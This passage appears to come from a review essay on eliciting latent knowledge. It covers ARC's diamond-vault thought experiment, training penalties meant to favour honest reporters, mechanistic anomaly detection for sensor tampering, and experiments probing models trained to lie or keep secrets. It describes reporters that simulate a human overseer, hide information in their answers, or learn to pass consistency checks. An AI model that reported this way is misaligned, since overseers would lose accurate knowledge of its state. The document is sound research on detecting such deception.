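With λ = 0.1 and one bad label in 1,000, the simulator's penalty must exceed the translator's by more than 0.01 for training to favor the translator. The owner could raise λ, but a large λ can also favor a reporter that gets easy questions wrong and has a lower penalty.

Christiano and colleagues set labelling errors aside, partly because they see several ways to reduce them and partly because a rule that reliably favours the translator would probably leave some margin for error. They describe their disagreement with Yudkowsky as being about what to work on first. When e is zero, only the sign of R_S − R_T matters, and even then a penalty that always gets the sign right is hard to find.

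### Penalties for length and computing time

A human simulator must contain a whole human world model, whereas a direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, so a penalty on the length of the reporter's description might favor the translator. But the simulator's length depends only on the human model, while the translator's can grow as the predictor becomes larger and less like that model. To count the people in a room, a translator might have to define people in terms of rigid bodies, then rigid bodies in terms of molecules, and so on down through atoms to fields. The number of physical layers is limited, but other kinds of mismatch might keep adding to the translator's length.

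The Game of Life example shows how the simulator can become more complex than the translator. The people in the example use the name D for a glider, which moves, for example, from position (4, 10) at step 30 to (5, 11) at step 34. They know how a D drifts, and that the disordered regions they call "Active" emit one on 2% of steps. The simulator needs all such rules for every object, whereas the translator needs a way to identify which cells make up a D.

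A glider fits in a box of three cells by three, so nine bits are enough to describe each shape it takes. The translator is then much the shorter of the two. Suppose instead that the people's familiar objects are larger patterns:

| Side of the box, in cells | Translator: bits to specify every cell | Simulator: bits to record the object's size |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 4 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 27 |

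The simulator also needs the rules for how objects move, collide and decay, but these rules needn't get much longer as the objects grow. If the rules take a million bits, the translator is shorter than the simulator for boxes up to about 1,000 cells across and longer for larger boxes. Christiano and colleagues claim only that the translator's length grows in proportion to the number of cells and the simulator's grows more slowly. Even this claim assumes that the objects are intricate, since a large pattern made of repeated parts has a short description.

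The same is true of computing time. The translator must compare every cell with the pattern, while the simulator works from block counts. If the blocks become coarser as the objects become larger, the simulator's computing time grows more slowly than the translator's.

A penalty on computing time still looks more promising than one on length, because the translator can reuse the results of the predictor's inference, while the simulator has to start from scratch in the human model. If the training questions required hard enough inference, looking up the answer might take less computation than inferring it in the human model. But it is difficult to find questions that are hard for the simulator and easy for the translator. A question about an encrypted message, for example, could be too hard for both. Even looking up an answer might be slow in a predictor with 10¹³ nodes. Christiano and colleagues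 could neither construct a suitable set of questions nor rule one out, and they left the problem open for research.

### Penalties for where the reporter looks

Another rule uses the order in which the predictor computes things. Suppose a robber takes the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen rips after the robber has left. A translator can answer "no" once the predictor has computed the theft, but a simulator can answer only after the predictor has computed whether the rip will show on camera. So the owner could penalise reporters for using quantities that the predictor computes late.

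Suppose a more careful robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and only then decides whether to steal the real one. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, although the theft is still undecided. The fastest reporter stops as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is there or that people will think it is. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, the penalty favors it.

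Another option, which Christiano and colleagues considered, is to penalise reporters that would work with many different predictors. A translator depends on the details of its particular predictor. It might detect a diamond by checking whether nodes 38 and 187 are equal, which would produce nonsense in almost any other network. A simulator needs only the video, so it works with any predictor that represents video in the same way.

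Their counterexample is a simulator that has memorised what the predictor should look like, makes a random spot check before each answer, and produces nonsense if the check fails. This simulator works with only one predictor. It has to memorise a lot if the predictor has a long description, but the Game of Life predictor follows three rules, however many cells it tracks. A real predictor, though, must also describe how the world starts out, including the people in it, and that description can't be short. They doubted that this would rescue the penalty but considered the question open.

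They were more hopeful about a related idea, which resembles Lewis's way of defining a term by a theory. The reporter would specify that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and occur in the earth's mantle, without spelling out which arrangement of quarks is a diamond. Training would then look for a function of the predictor's state that fits these facts. A few facts might pick out diamonds, and everything else people know about diamonds would serve as a check. But the function "people would think this is a diamond" can fit the same facts. The designer needs a family of functions that excludes it, and it isn't clear that one exists.

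### Correlations that could expose a simulator

A simulator's answers may each look plausible but be implausible as a set. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops them. Over some range of plans, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened.

Let X be an innocent-looking feature of a plan, such as reading one memory location over and over. This can corrupt the camera, and the predictor accounts for that by assigning a 49% chance of tampering given X. People notice X but don't recognize the risk, so their estimate stays at 1%. The predictor therefore assigns a probability of about 50% to a reassuring picture, while people assign 2%.

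The simulator takes the 50% from the predictor, because that is a fact about the footage, and then explains the footage as a person would. To a person, tampering and a successful defence are equally likely explanations, so each gets half:

| Given X | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 25% | 49% |
| Diamond safe | 25% | 1% |
| Both | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Both, if the two were independent | 6% | 0.5% |

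If people treat the two events as independent beforehand, the simulator's figure for both is closer to 0.25%, which widens the gap. In the simulator's answers, tampering and safety almost exclude each other, because a person who has one explanation for a reassuring picture doesn't need the other. The translator's answers don't show this pattern, because the predictor worked forwards from causes.

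People can look for this without understanding X. They can see that reassuring pictures are more common than they expected when X is present, and penalise a reporter whose explanations then become negatively correlated. A vault with resources for only one of the two actions would produce some real negative correlation, but the simulator's correlation would be stronger.

A bad reporter could learn to pass the test. It would start with the simulator's answers, find pairs of events that are suspiciously correlated in them, and shift the probabilities to counteract the correlation without changing what they imply about the footage. The right direction for the shift depends on whether people expect too many reassuring pictures or too few. Finding this out by running the predictor many times would take a lot of compute, but an intermediate model might reveal most of the relevant human errors with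 a tiny fraction of the compute needed for direct translation. For example, if the human model has size N and the predictor has size 10¹² × N, the intermediate model might have size 2N.

The cheat could look more consistent than the truth, since it can push the correlations past zero. Christiano and colleagues admitted that they had very little idea whether this ruined the approach. Their general doubt about whether consistency alone can expose every false story is easier to assess. If it could, people could discover the truth just by looking for a consistent story, but in practice they also rely on judgements about which stories are simple.

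### What the prize entrants tried

Many entrants started from a difference between the two reporters. When two situations produce the same footage, a simulator gives the same answer in both, but a translator may give different answers. So perhaps training should reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state.

The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a reporter that uses this state as a random seed. Suppose a person watching some footage would think it 90% likely that the diamond is safe. The reporter reads an arbitrary digit in the predictor's state, answers "no" if the digit is 7, and answers "yes" otherwise. Its answers vary with the state and are "yes" about as often as the person would expect, but they don't depend on whether the diamond is safe.

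A reward for useful variation is harder to cheat. In the most common proposal of this kind, a second AI has to reconstruct the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers. The reporter could hide information in its choice of words, which a designer could counter by allowing only short answers that must agree with one another. The reporter could then hide information in its answers about facts that the footage leaves open, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The designer can drop irrelevant questions like that one. But when tampering is plausible, the footage also leaves open whether tampering occurred, so the reporter may hide information in its answer to the question the owner cares about.

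Other entrants proposed running part of the predictor's reasoning through a human model. The predictor does some of its computation, and the reporter translates its state into human terms. A second AI draws conclusions from the translation as a person would, only better. The reporter translates those conclusions back for the predictor, which then continues. An honest translation would let the second AI do useful work, but simulating a human would not help, because the system would have to do the human reasoning before the second AI received anything.

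Here too, ARC found that the reporter can make better use of the second AI by answering dishonestly. Suppose the predictor needs the result of some computation C. The reporter can describe a room with a computer in the corner that is running C, and add that everything depends on its output. The second AI will then work out C, which may be close to the best possible use of its effort, even though the description has almost nothing to do with what is happening in the vault.

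One proposal, similar to following a feature from when it first forms, is to start with a predictor simple enough that direct translation is the easiest strategy for the reporter. The predictor is then made more powerful in small steps, and the reporter is updated a little at each step. Many machine-learning researchers hope that honesty will persist through training for roughly this reason. However, a predictor can acquire a second way of forecasting, as when one that tracks gliders begins to track cells as well. The predictor can phase in the new method gradually, but a direct translator needs a complete new mapping to human concepts as soon as the method has any weight. Adding a human simulator for the new part may be easier, which would leave the reporter honest about only some of the predictor's knowledge.

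ARC's verdicts on these proposals all let the breaker choose the predictor, and several depend on further pessimistic assumptions, which is why ARC gave prizes to proposals it could still break. A company with a real model could reasonably use them anyway. When asked what they would do with a powerful AI and little time to prepare, Christiano and colleagues said they would train many reporters with different data and penalties and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering, so one honest reporter would be enough to block a bad plan. Keeping only the answers on which reporters agree, as some entrants proposed, has nearly the opposite effect, because human simulators tend to agree with one another.

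### Asking why the answers fit together

The approach that most interested Christiano and colleagues in 2021 examines why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room at minute 10 to be there at minute 11, and the answers of both a translator and a simulator will usually fit that expectation. The translator's answers might be consistent because the predictor has one neuron for each of these facts and a strong connection from the first to the second. The simulator's answers are consistent because it searches for a story that people will find coherent. A designer who could trace these reasons could penalise consistency that comes from such a search.

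They were frank about how vague this was. They had no definition of a reason, and offered several possibilities. One of their suggestions for using reasons treats the intended correspondence as a hypothesis, H: the human and the predictor are reasoning about the same reality, and this reporter matches the right parts of their models. The designer would accept the reporter if

P(reason | H) / P(reason | random reporter)

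is large enough to outweigh how improbable H was to begin with. If H started at one in a billion, the reason would have to be well over a billion times as likely under H. A simulator would fail because its own search already accounts for the consistency, which leaves H with nothing to explain. The test doesn't define what it is for part of a network to correspond to a diamond. It looks for evidence that some such correspondence holds, much as a decipherer becomes confident in a reading when unrelated passages begin to make sense.

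### From reasons to anomalies

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had moved almost entirely to mechanistic anomaly detection by November 2022, when it published a forum post about the approach. The method starts with cases where the camera shows a diamond because one is there. It finds an explanation of how the predictor's computation produces that picture, then checks whether the same explanation covers a new case.

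ARC turned to heuristic arguments for explanations. These are weaker than proofs, and new considerations can overturn them. Someone using a heuristic argument assumes that quantities are independent until a connection is pointed out. In the glider example, the estimate that unrelated sensors would rarely fire at just the right interval came from this kind of reasoning.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses the same kind of threshold here as in the glider example, to allow for unnoticed tampering in the training data. ARC calls a set of reasons "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the reassuring pictures in training, and the method flags a new picture unless every such set also covers it. Suppose an undisturbed diamond accounts for 98% of the training pictures, a guard who stops a thief for 1.9%, and tampering for 0.1%. If ε is 0.5%, all plausibly good sets include the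 first two reasons but not all include tampering, so the method flags tampering and accepts the guard's intervention. If ε is 2%, the undisturbed diamond alone is a plausibly good set, so the method flags the guard's intervention too.

The arithmetic works only if the reasons are already divided into a list, like the terms of a sum. ARC notes that if one may pick and choose individual cases, some plausibly good reason will cover any new case, including tampering. The owner no longer has to say which feature is the diamond, but the reference problem returns because someone has to say when two events in the network happen for the same reason. Different ways of grouping the events will lead to different verdicts.

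*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, an essay by a former ARC researcher, illustrates this point with a case where no nanobots appeared in training. A robber sends a swarm of them to lift the diamond, the vault's AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond drops back into place. The researcher finds it hard to believe that any natural boundary would count this as the usual reason for the diamond to appear safe and tampering as an unusual one. Others at ARC expected false alarms only in more outlandish cases, but the researcher isn't sure this is a real disagreement, since nobody has an algorithm whose behaviour they could disagree about.

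ARC's answer, as the author describes it, is that tampering is fragile. Removing half the actions from an honest plan may let the robber take the diamond, but both cameras will then show an empty pedestal. Removing half the actions from a tampering plan may leave one camera showing a diamond and the other showing none. The owner could therefore use the predictor to see what the cameras would show if only parts of each plan were carried out, and reject any plan for which they would disagree. This avoids the question of what "diamond" refers to, since it requires only that the cameras agree.

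The essay calls the idea clever but lists several problems. A plan with 20 actions has more than a million subsets, though a good search might not need to check them all. If an AI hires people to do the tampering, each part of its plan either works completely or fails completely. And if the robber attacks the cameras as well as the diamond, half of an honest defence protects only one of the two, so the method rejects an honest plan. According to the essay, ARC acknowledges this last problem and has no solution to it.

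ARC often worked on an easier version of the problem, in which a slow, trusted model T already gives the right answers and the task is to notice quickly when a faster model U is about to give a different one. An anomaly is then a disagreement with T, so the question of reference doesn't arise. The author still doubts that T helps much. If U is a strong chess program and T works through every possible continuation, the two will often choose the same move, but U may have no parts that correspond to the steps in T.

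*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested a large variety of detectors on models with planted quirks and found that they worked well on only some tasks. In an interview with ARC's Mark Xu, Filan (2023) treated the link between a mechanistic anomaly and bad behaviour as a core problem in its own right. Even with a perfect detector of unusual mechanisms, the owner would still have to decide which of those mechanisms had led to the loss of the diamond.

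### Where the programme stands in 2026

The Alignment Research Center's current work is less directly related to the vault example. It uses formal explanations of networks to estimate their outputs better than random sampling does. Sampling is poor at finding rare events, so if a model tampers once in a million runs, 10,000 random runs will miss it about 99% of the time. The center reports fairly general methods that compete with sampling on certain mathematical problems, and in 2026 it opened a public contest to improve its estimates for simple networks with random weights.

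According to *competing with sampling*, a third-party summary of an update that ARC's Eric Neyman posted in November 2025, these explanations may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, provided an algorithm can use them to estimate the average of C(M(x)). M is the model, x is an input, and C is a check on the model's output. For the owner of the vault, C would have to be something like "the diamond is gone". If C only checks what the cameras show, even an excellent estimate won't tell the owner how often the diamond is gone. This work therefore doesn't solve the reference problem, because it takes C as given. ARC also hoped to test whether outputs look good for the right reasons, but that part of its plan is mostly on hold.

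Mechanistic anomaly detection offers a partial answer because it relies on ARC's rule that a word refers to whatever normally produces a certain pattern. This rule is a substantive theory of reference, and it doesn't require a definition of a diamond. But the approach still needs a way to find causes in a large network and a principled way to decide whether two causes are the same.

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues reported that Christiano saw perhaps a 50% chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case, and a 25% chance that major progress would change their picture within a year. They thought there might be no fundamental difficulty, only a series of technical ones. On its 2026 home page, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives no comparable figure, but it commits to working on similar theoretical problems until it becomes more pessimistic about solving them or grows enough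 to branch out. The former researcher is more pessimistic, and worries more about the lack of any concrete algorithm than about all the theoretical obstacles.

Nobody has shown that worst-case ELK is impossible. Each counterexample defeats a particular training rule, using a predictor constructed to make that rule fail. Most of them work only if direct translation is longer or slower than simulating a person. Whether that is true of the networks people actually train is an empirical question that the builder-breaker game can't settle.

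## Do present models represent the things people ask about?

If trained networks already use human concepts, direct translation is short, because the reporter only has to find the quantity that tracks the diamond and read it off. In ARC's worst case, there may be no such quantity. Experiments can help determine which case is closer to the truth for the networks people build.

Few experiments reproduce the vault owner's problem, though. An experiment that does so needs a case where the truth differs from what a person would believe, because otherwise a direct translator and a human simulator give the same answers. It also needs a model that divides the world differently from people. None of the main experiments clearly meets both conditions, and several meet neither.

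### A truth probe that reads the expected answer

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) reproduces part of the problem in a real network. The model's instructions state a secret bit, 0 or 1, and someone claiming to be an ally or a rival asks for it. Training rewards true answers to allies and false answers to rivals. The main model, Gemma-2-9B, learned to lie to rivals every time. Jayabahu then trained linear probes to read the secret bit from a weighted sum of the network's activations.

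The usual score for such a probe is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen case where the bit is 1 above a randomly chosen case where it is 0. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that always ranks the two cases backwards scores 0.

A probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals. With an ally, the true bit is always the answer the task calls for, so the training labels can't determine which of the two the probe reads. With a rival, the expected answer is the opposite of the true bit, so a probe that scores 0.006 for the truth scores 0.994 for the expected answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for the truth on the same activations. The information was therefore present, and the first probe's low score is not evidence that the model hides the truth from its own later layers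 when it lies.

This is the same ambiguity as in the two-latent example, with the expected answer in place of "d or k". Labelling cases where the two readings differ would resolve it here too. An experimenter who sets the bit can do that, but an owner facing undetectable fakes cannot.

A probe's accuracy with allies does not predict how it will score with rivals. Two other models learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, and in those models the probes trained on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth with rivals. Jayabahu also compared two probes on Llama-3.1-8B under one version of its instructions, one trained on that version and the other on a different version. Both were perfect on new conversations with allies, but with rivals the first scored 0.080 and the second 0.986.

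The experiment separates a fact from the answer the task calls for. That answer is only a stand-in for a person's belief, because nobody in the experiment looks at evidence and draws a conclusion. The experiment also involves no ontology mismatch. The instructions state the bit outright, so the successful probe may be reading a copy of the prompt. Jayabahu tried a version where the model had to infer the bit, but none of the models reliably deceived rivals in it.

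### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

Probes often find information that a model's answers don't show. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, investigated how much of it is really hidden. They gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 logic problems, half with valid conclusions, and asked whether each conclusion followed from its premises. The model answered "yes" every time, but a linear probe separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96, even for forms of argument the probe hadn't been trained on.

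Most of this knowledge was in the model's output scores. Before it answers, the model scores "yes" and "no", and the difference between the two scores ranked the conclusions at 0.89. The "yes" score was always higher, so the model always answered "yes". Moving the threshold away from zero by a single fitted amount raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter version of the model, the probe beat the output scores by only 0.008.

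Villuri and colleagues use the comparison to distinguish three situations in which a model's answers look uninformative:

| Situation | Output scores rank the cases well? | Probe ranks them well? | What would recover the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Yes | Yes | Moving the threshold |
| Concealed | No | Yes | Reading the activations |
| Absent | No | No | Nothing that a linear probe can find |

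The last situation appeared in a task about following an ant's moves on a grid. On long paths the output scores reached 0.54 and the probe 0.58, which is reasonable evidence of ignorance because the model couldn't do the task. A predictor with a messy ontology could produce the same result without being ignorant, if it stored information about the diamond nonlinearly. If a model performed well on a task but probes failed to find the concepts people use in it, that would be one sign of a mismatch. The logic problems show no such pattern, and they involve no human belief that differs from the truth.

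Other researchers train models to keep secrets. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), a model gives hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Both questioning the model from outside and reading its activations recovered the word. Later that year, in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, the same group trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge, such as the fact that the user is female, while denying it. They got their best results in every setting without looking inside the model, by writing the beginning of its reply and letting it continue.

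These secrets are things people have ordinary words for, and the researchers know the answers. The experiments separate the information a model uses from what it outputs, so they concern honesty more than translation. The same reservation applies to *MechELK* (2026), which reports identifying latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's output was wrong or evasive. These cases differ from ELK, where the overseer is also mistaken.

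### Consistency without labels, and two characters called Alice and Bob

Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, is meant to avoid the overseer's mistakes by using no labels. It trains a probe on pairs of a statement and its negation, so that the probe's probabilities for the two add up to about one. Another term in the training objective stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything.

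Truth meets this condition, but so does any property that belongs to exactly one statement in each pair. If people have an opinion about every pair, a probe that gives 1 to the statement most people believe and 0 to the other satisfies the objective perfectly. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein make this objection in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), with "believed by most Westerners" as one of their examples. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues had similarly argued in 2023 that the method can pick out other prominent features.

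Mallen, Brumley and colleagues ran the best-known experiment modelled on ELK, reported in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They trained 96 models on 12 kinds of question. The models were trained to answer correctly if the prompt mentioned Alice and, if it mentioned Bob, to make a systematic mistake, such as accepting a sum whose first digit is one too high. The researchers then trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest.

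They measured how much of the gap between Bob's answers and the truth a probe recovered:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the average AUROC of a probe trained to give Bob's answers, 0.53, and the ceiling is the average for a probe trained on correct answers with Alice, 0.87. The best method reached 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap. When the researchers changed only the character, the best method recovered 89%. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% on the harder test, which changed both character and difficulty, but only 15% when the researchers trained it on all the questions, as its inventors intended.

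Probes in the middle layers usually still tracked the correct answer when Bob appeared, but some in later layers tracked the model's upcoming output instead. Mallen and colleagues point out that the training labels fit both kinds of probe, since the correct answer and the model's output are the same when Alice appears.

This is good evidence that a network can keep track of a correct answer while giving a wrong one. But Alice is right about every question, hard or easy, so a probe that tracked what she would say would score as well as one that tracked the truth. A test for a human simulator would need a character who is right about easy questions and honestly mistaken about hard ones, with training labels only from the easy ones.

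Mallen and colleagues mention a 2023 benchmark by Fabien Roger and others that is closer to the vault. Its models learn to predict several measurements of an outcome, and probes are trained only on cases where the measurements are accurate. The benchmark tests whether the probes still track the outcome when the measurements are wrong. A person who trusted the measurements would be mistaken in those cases, so the benchmark separates the two reporters, although the outcomes are still things people have concepts for.

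### When a probed feature counts as a belief

A probe can find a feature that correlates with the truth without showing that the model believes anything. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling such a feature belief-like, each of which can be met to varying degrees.

| Criterion | What it requires | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded answers are mostly right where the model should know the truth | Settled facts about capital cities |
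| Coherence | The answers fit together logically, and rewording a sentence doesn't change them | "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" |
| Uniformity | The same way of decoding works across subjects | A probe for facts about cities also works for numbers |
| Use | The model relies on the feature when it produces its output | Change the feature so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" counts as false, and see whether the model still recommends an umbrella |

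Requiring accuracy resembles Davidson's principle of charity, but accuracy alone isn't enough. An earlier method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell produced probes that looked highly accurate, but none of the test sentences contained "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

Later probes do better. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that some directions in a network's activations separate true from false statements, and still do so on new sets of statements, including negated ones. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether such probes rely on wording. A classifier given only the words of each statement did little better than chance on most of the datasets, so wording alone doesn't explain the result. But Marks and Tegmark found that the direction can differ between plain and negated statements about cities,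 which Herrmann and Levinstein count as weak evidence against uniformity.

The criteria are sensible for rejecting bad candidates, but "most people would believe this" could meet all of them. Researchers need settled facts to test accuracy, and most people are right about many of them. Popular opinion is also fairly coherent and covers every subject. As for use, tracking what people believe would help a model predict human writing, perhaps more than tracking what is true. Herrmann and Levinstein hope that the criteria will work better together than separately. They set aside the question of what a model's states refer to, so researchers using their account would still need a theory of reference to establish that a belief was about the diamond.

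### Decoders that answer in words

Unlike a probe, which answers one question, a reporter has to answer any question people ask it. The closest thing to a reporter so far is probably the activation oracle. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in English. In one demonstration, the other model had been trained to hint at a secret word, "tree", and the oracle identified both the word and the aim of the game. The researchers found that more varied training improved the oracles' performance in situations unlike those they were trained on.

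It is hard to know where an oracle's answers come from. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle can do well by working out what text the model was reading and then answering from that text. This shortcut has the same form as the indirect mapping c*, which also goes through the observation.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) gives evidence that this matters in practice. It reports good results on a common test of such methods without any access to the activations. The descriptions also often reflected what the describing model had learned about the world, and could miss information that only the model under study contained. In the vault, a decoder of this kind could describe transistors only if it had learned about them separately. The secret word avoids part of the problem because it never appears in the prompt, but a decoder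 might still guess it from the model's hints.

Natural language autoencoders, a related method, need no questions and answers for training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how they work. A copy of the model describes an activation in four or five short fragments of English, and a second network tries to rebuild the activation from the description. In the notation of *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), z is the activation, v the description and AR(v) the rebuilt activation. The reward is

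r(z, v) = −2(1 − cos(z, AR(v))).

The cosine is 1 when the two activations point the same way, which gives the highest possible reward, zero. If they are at right angles, the reward is −2.

The reward in this formula doesn't depend on whether the description is true. If both networks swapped the words "diamond" and "egg", the reward would stay the same, just as Putnam's reshuffled interpretation leaves every sentence's truth value unchanged. A complete swap is unlikely when the describing network starts as a language model that already uses English, but smaller errors may barely reduce the reward.

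*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on 40 conversations. A second model had to choose between the true description of an activation and a description of another activation, and it chose correctly in all 320 comparisons. It chose correctly only 56% to 64% of the time when the wrong description was instead a fluent one that matched the true description except for one, two or four false claims. This is a serious weakness for the vault's owner, because "the diamond is on the pedestal" might be the one false claim in an otherwise accurate description.

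Training for longer doesn't necessarily help. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that descriptions of activations became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour as training continued, but also gained more details that the context didn't support. They propose training on the whole range of activations that fit a description, since two ranges can differ even when their averages are the same.

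A decoder can also pass on information by quoting the original text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers fed in activations from 12 consecutive positions in a text. On average, the descriptions repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary method. The last 12 tokens alone accounted for 64% of the variation in the activations, compared with about 80% for the full method. Based on their other scores, the researchers don't think quoting is a major problem at present. It would be one for ELK, because a reporter that mostly repeats what the model read leaves the owner to interpret the evidence.

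None of these tests gives the overseer misleading evidence and checks whether the decoder's answers match that evidence or the facts. They also all use language models, whose training data is full of human concepts.

### Whether different networks converge

If different networks arrive at the same concepts, those concepts probably reflect something outside any one network. Such convergence would support the theory of natural latents and make it more likely that people and models share concepts too. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks become more alike as they grow, even when some process text and others images. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes this as convergence to a shared statistical model of reality.

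The most striking evidence for something like this comes from translating between text encoders, which turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes vec2vec, a method that learned to convert one encoder's embeddings into another's without any examples of the same text in both. The translated embedding was closest to the right text's embedding 99% of the time for one pair of encoders and 95% for another. Two simpler methods scored close to zero.

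This result counts against the idea that structure can never pick out a correspondence. The method compares only the geometry of two sets of embeddings, but that geometry is irregular enough to leave few ways of fitting one set onto the other, whereas Newman's objection allowed any relation at all. Both encoders process human language, though, and learned from similar material. A predictor trained on video might not match a human vocabulary as well.

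#### How strong the trend is

Researchers disagree about the general trend, partly because they measure similarity in different ways. One measure compares local neighbourhoods. For each input, researchers list the inputs that each network treats as most similar to it, then count the overlap between the two lists. If each list has ten entries and three appear in both, the score is 0.3. Global measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the pattern of similarities among all the inputs.

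*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" and extends the claim to the human brain, but acknowledges that nobody agrees on what the representations converge to. Gröger and colleagues, who revisited the hypothesis, are more sceptical. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they compared each similarity score with what chance would produce for networks of that size. After this correction, global similarity largely stopped growing with scale, but local similarity still grew. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the correction itself may have removed the global trend, because of how it handled the best match over many layers, and treats global convergence as an open question.

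*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that training made language models less alike, with a CKA similarity of 0.864 for models with random weights and 0.612 for trained ones. It attributes much of the similarity to shared architecture rather than to learning about the world. Most of the convergence was in the layers that process the input, and there was more of it on problems that the models got wrong. Because untrained networks can also score high, a high score alone is weak evidence that trained networks share concepts, though they may still do so.

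*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) gives a further reason for doubt. Three of the four models tested grouped words about related topics together, but only one reliably grouped synonyms that looked different on the page. The paper suggests that the models may share statistics about which words occur together more than a deeper grasp of meaning.

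#### Agreement on the wrong thing

Even perfect convergence wouldn't show that networks represent the diamond. If the diamond and the picture of it always go together in the training footage, every network might converge on the picture. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a general version of this objection, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. A state that occurs in response to both diamonds and fakes might represent diamonds and sometimes be mistaken, or it might correctly represent "a diamond or a fake". Agreement between two networks doesn't settle which of these it represents. The paper suggests that a stronger hypothesis would have to take into account how a network uses its representations.

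The published comparisons also mostly leave out the kind of model that ELK is about, which predicts the results of actions, as the vault's predictor does. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have studied convergence in models of images and language but have hardly explored it in models of this kind. Comparing such models across different sensors, with some of the footage faked, would be more informative about ELK than comparing more language models.

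#### Features that change when researchers start again

A related test is to run one tool twice on the same network and compare the concepts it finds. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each activation as a combination of a few of them. Researchers often treat these directions, or features, as the network's concepts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several sparse autoencoders on the same network and data, changing only the random starting point. With a dictionary of about 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both versions. Paulo and Belrose conclude that such a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a list of the features the network really uses.

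*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) makes this less worrying. The features that reappear across runs carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the model's output. Those that don't reappear have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare details of wording. They also seem to come from regions that do reappear. For example, two runs can find the same plane but describe it with different pairs of directions.

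The important features may be fairly stable across training runs, but someone who labels a single feature "diamond" should check that it reappears in a second run. That check can reveal whether the feature was an accident of training, but not whether it represents a diamond or a convincing picture of one, since a feature for either could reappear every time.

### What a model can and can't put into words

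A network may never be able to report some of what it represents. In July 2026 Anthropic published a study of this, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and a summary, *A global workspace in language models*. The researchers looked for the part of a model's activity that the model can talk about.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation in layer ℓ would alter the model's present and later output. They average this effect over many positions in 1,000 texts:

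J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t.

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation in layer ℓ at position t, and h_final,t′ is the activation in the last layer at the same or a later position. If we multiply an activation by J_ℓ and then apply the model's usual step for turning final activations into words, we get a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output at some point.

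When the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. After the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6, so it had been using "spider" to reach its answer.

To find out how much of a concept takes this form, the researchers split the model's representation of each concept into a word part, which combined a few of the lens's word directions, and a remainder. The word part made up only 6–7% of the variance. When they asked the model to think of something and name it, swapping the word part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

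The remainder is most of the model's representation of ordinary concepts such as sports and countries, so it isn't necessarily full of ideas that people lack. But the result shows that a small part of a representation can control what the model reports about it, which is a reason to be cautious about any reporter trained on the model's statements.

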